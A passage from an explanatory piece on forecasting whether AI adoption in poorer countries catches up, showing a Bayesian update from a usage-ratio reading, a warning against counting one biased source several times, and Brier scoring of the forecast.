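| Widening | 20% | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 2% |

Each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of the products, 0.557. The column adds up to 99% because of rounding. The probability that the statement is true rises to 0.43 × 80% + 0.54 × 5%, or about 37%. If the reading had been 0.56 instead, the probability of catch-up would have dropped to 6% and the probability that the statement is true to 9%.

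A flat reading counts heavily against catch-up, because a late starter should be gaining visibly by mid-2027. A single good reading isn't enough to prove catch-up.

If Microsoft's method exaggerates use in the South, it will do so every quarter, so treating each quarter's figure as separate evidence is a common mistake. A forecaster who counted the same 0.60 four times would raise the probability of catch-up from 30% to about 65%, despite having learned little more than from counting it once. It is safer to update once a year, or to wait until a different source, such as a household survey, agrees.

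In March 2029 the forecaster can score the forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the ratio ends at 0.60, the statement is false, so someone who had said 27% scores 0.07 and someone who had said 80% scores 0.64. One score means little because of luck, but scores across several rows and both dates would begin to show whose view of AI in poor countries was right.
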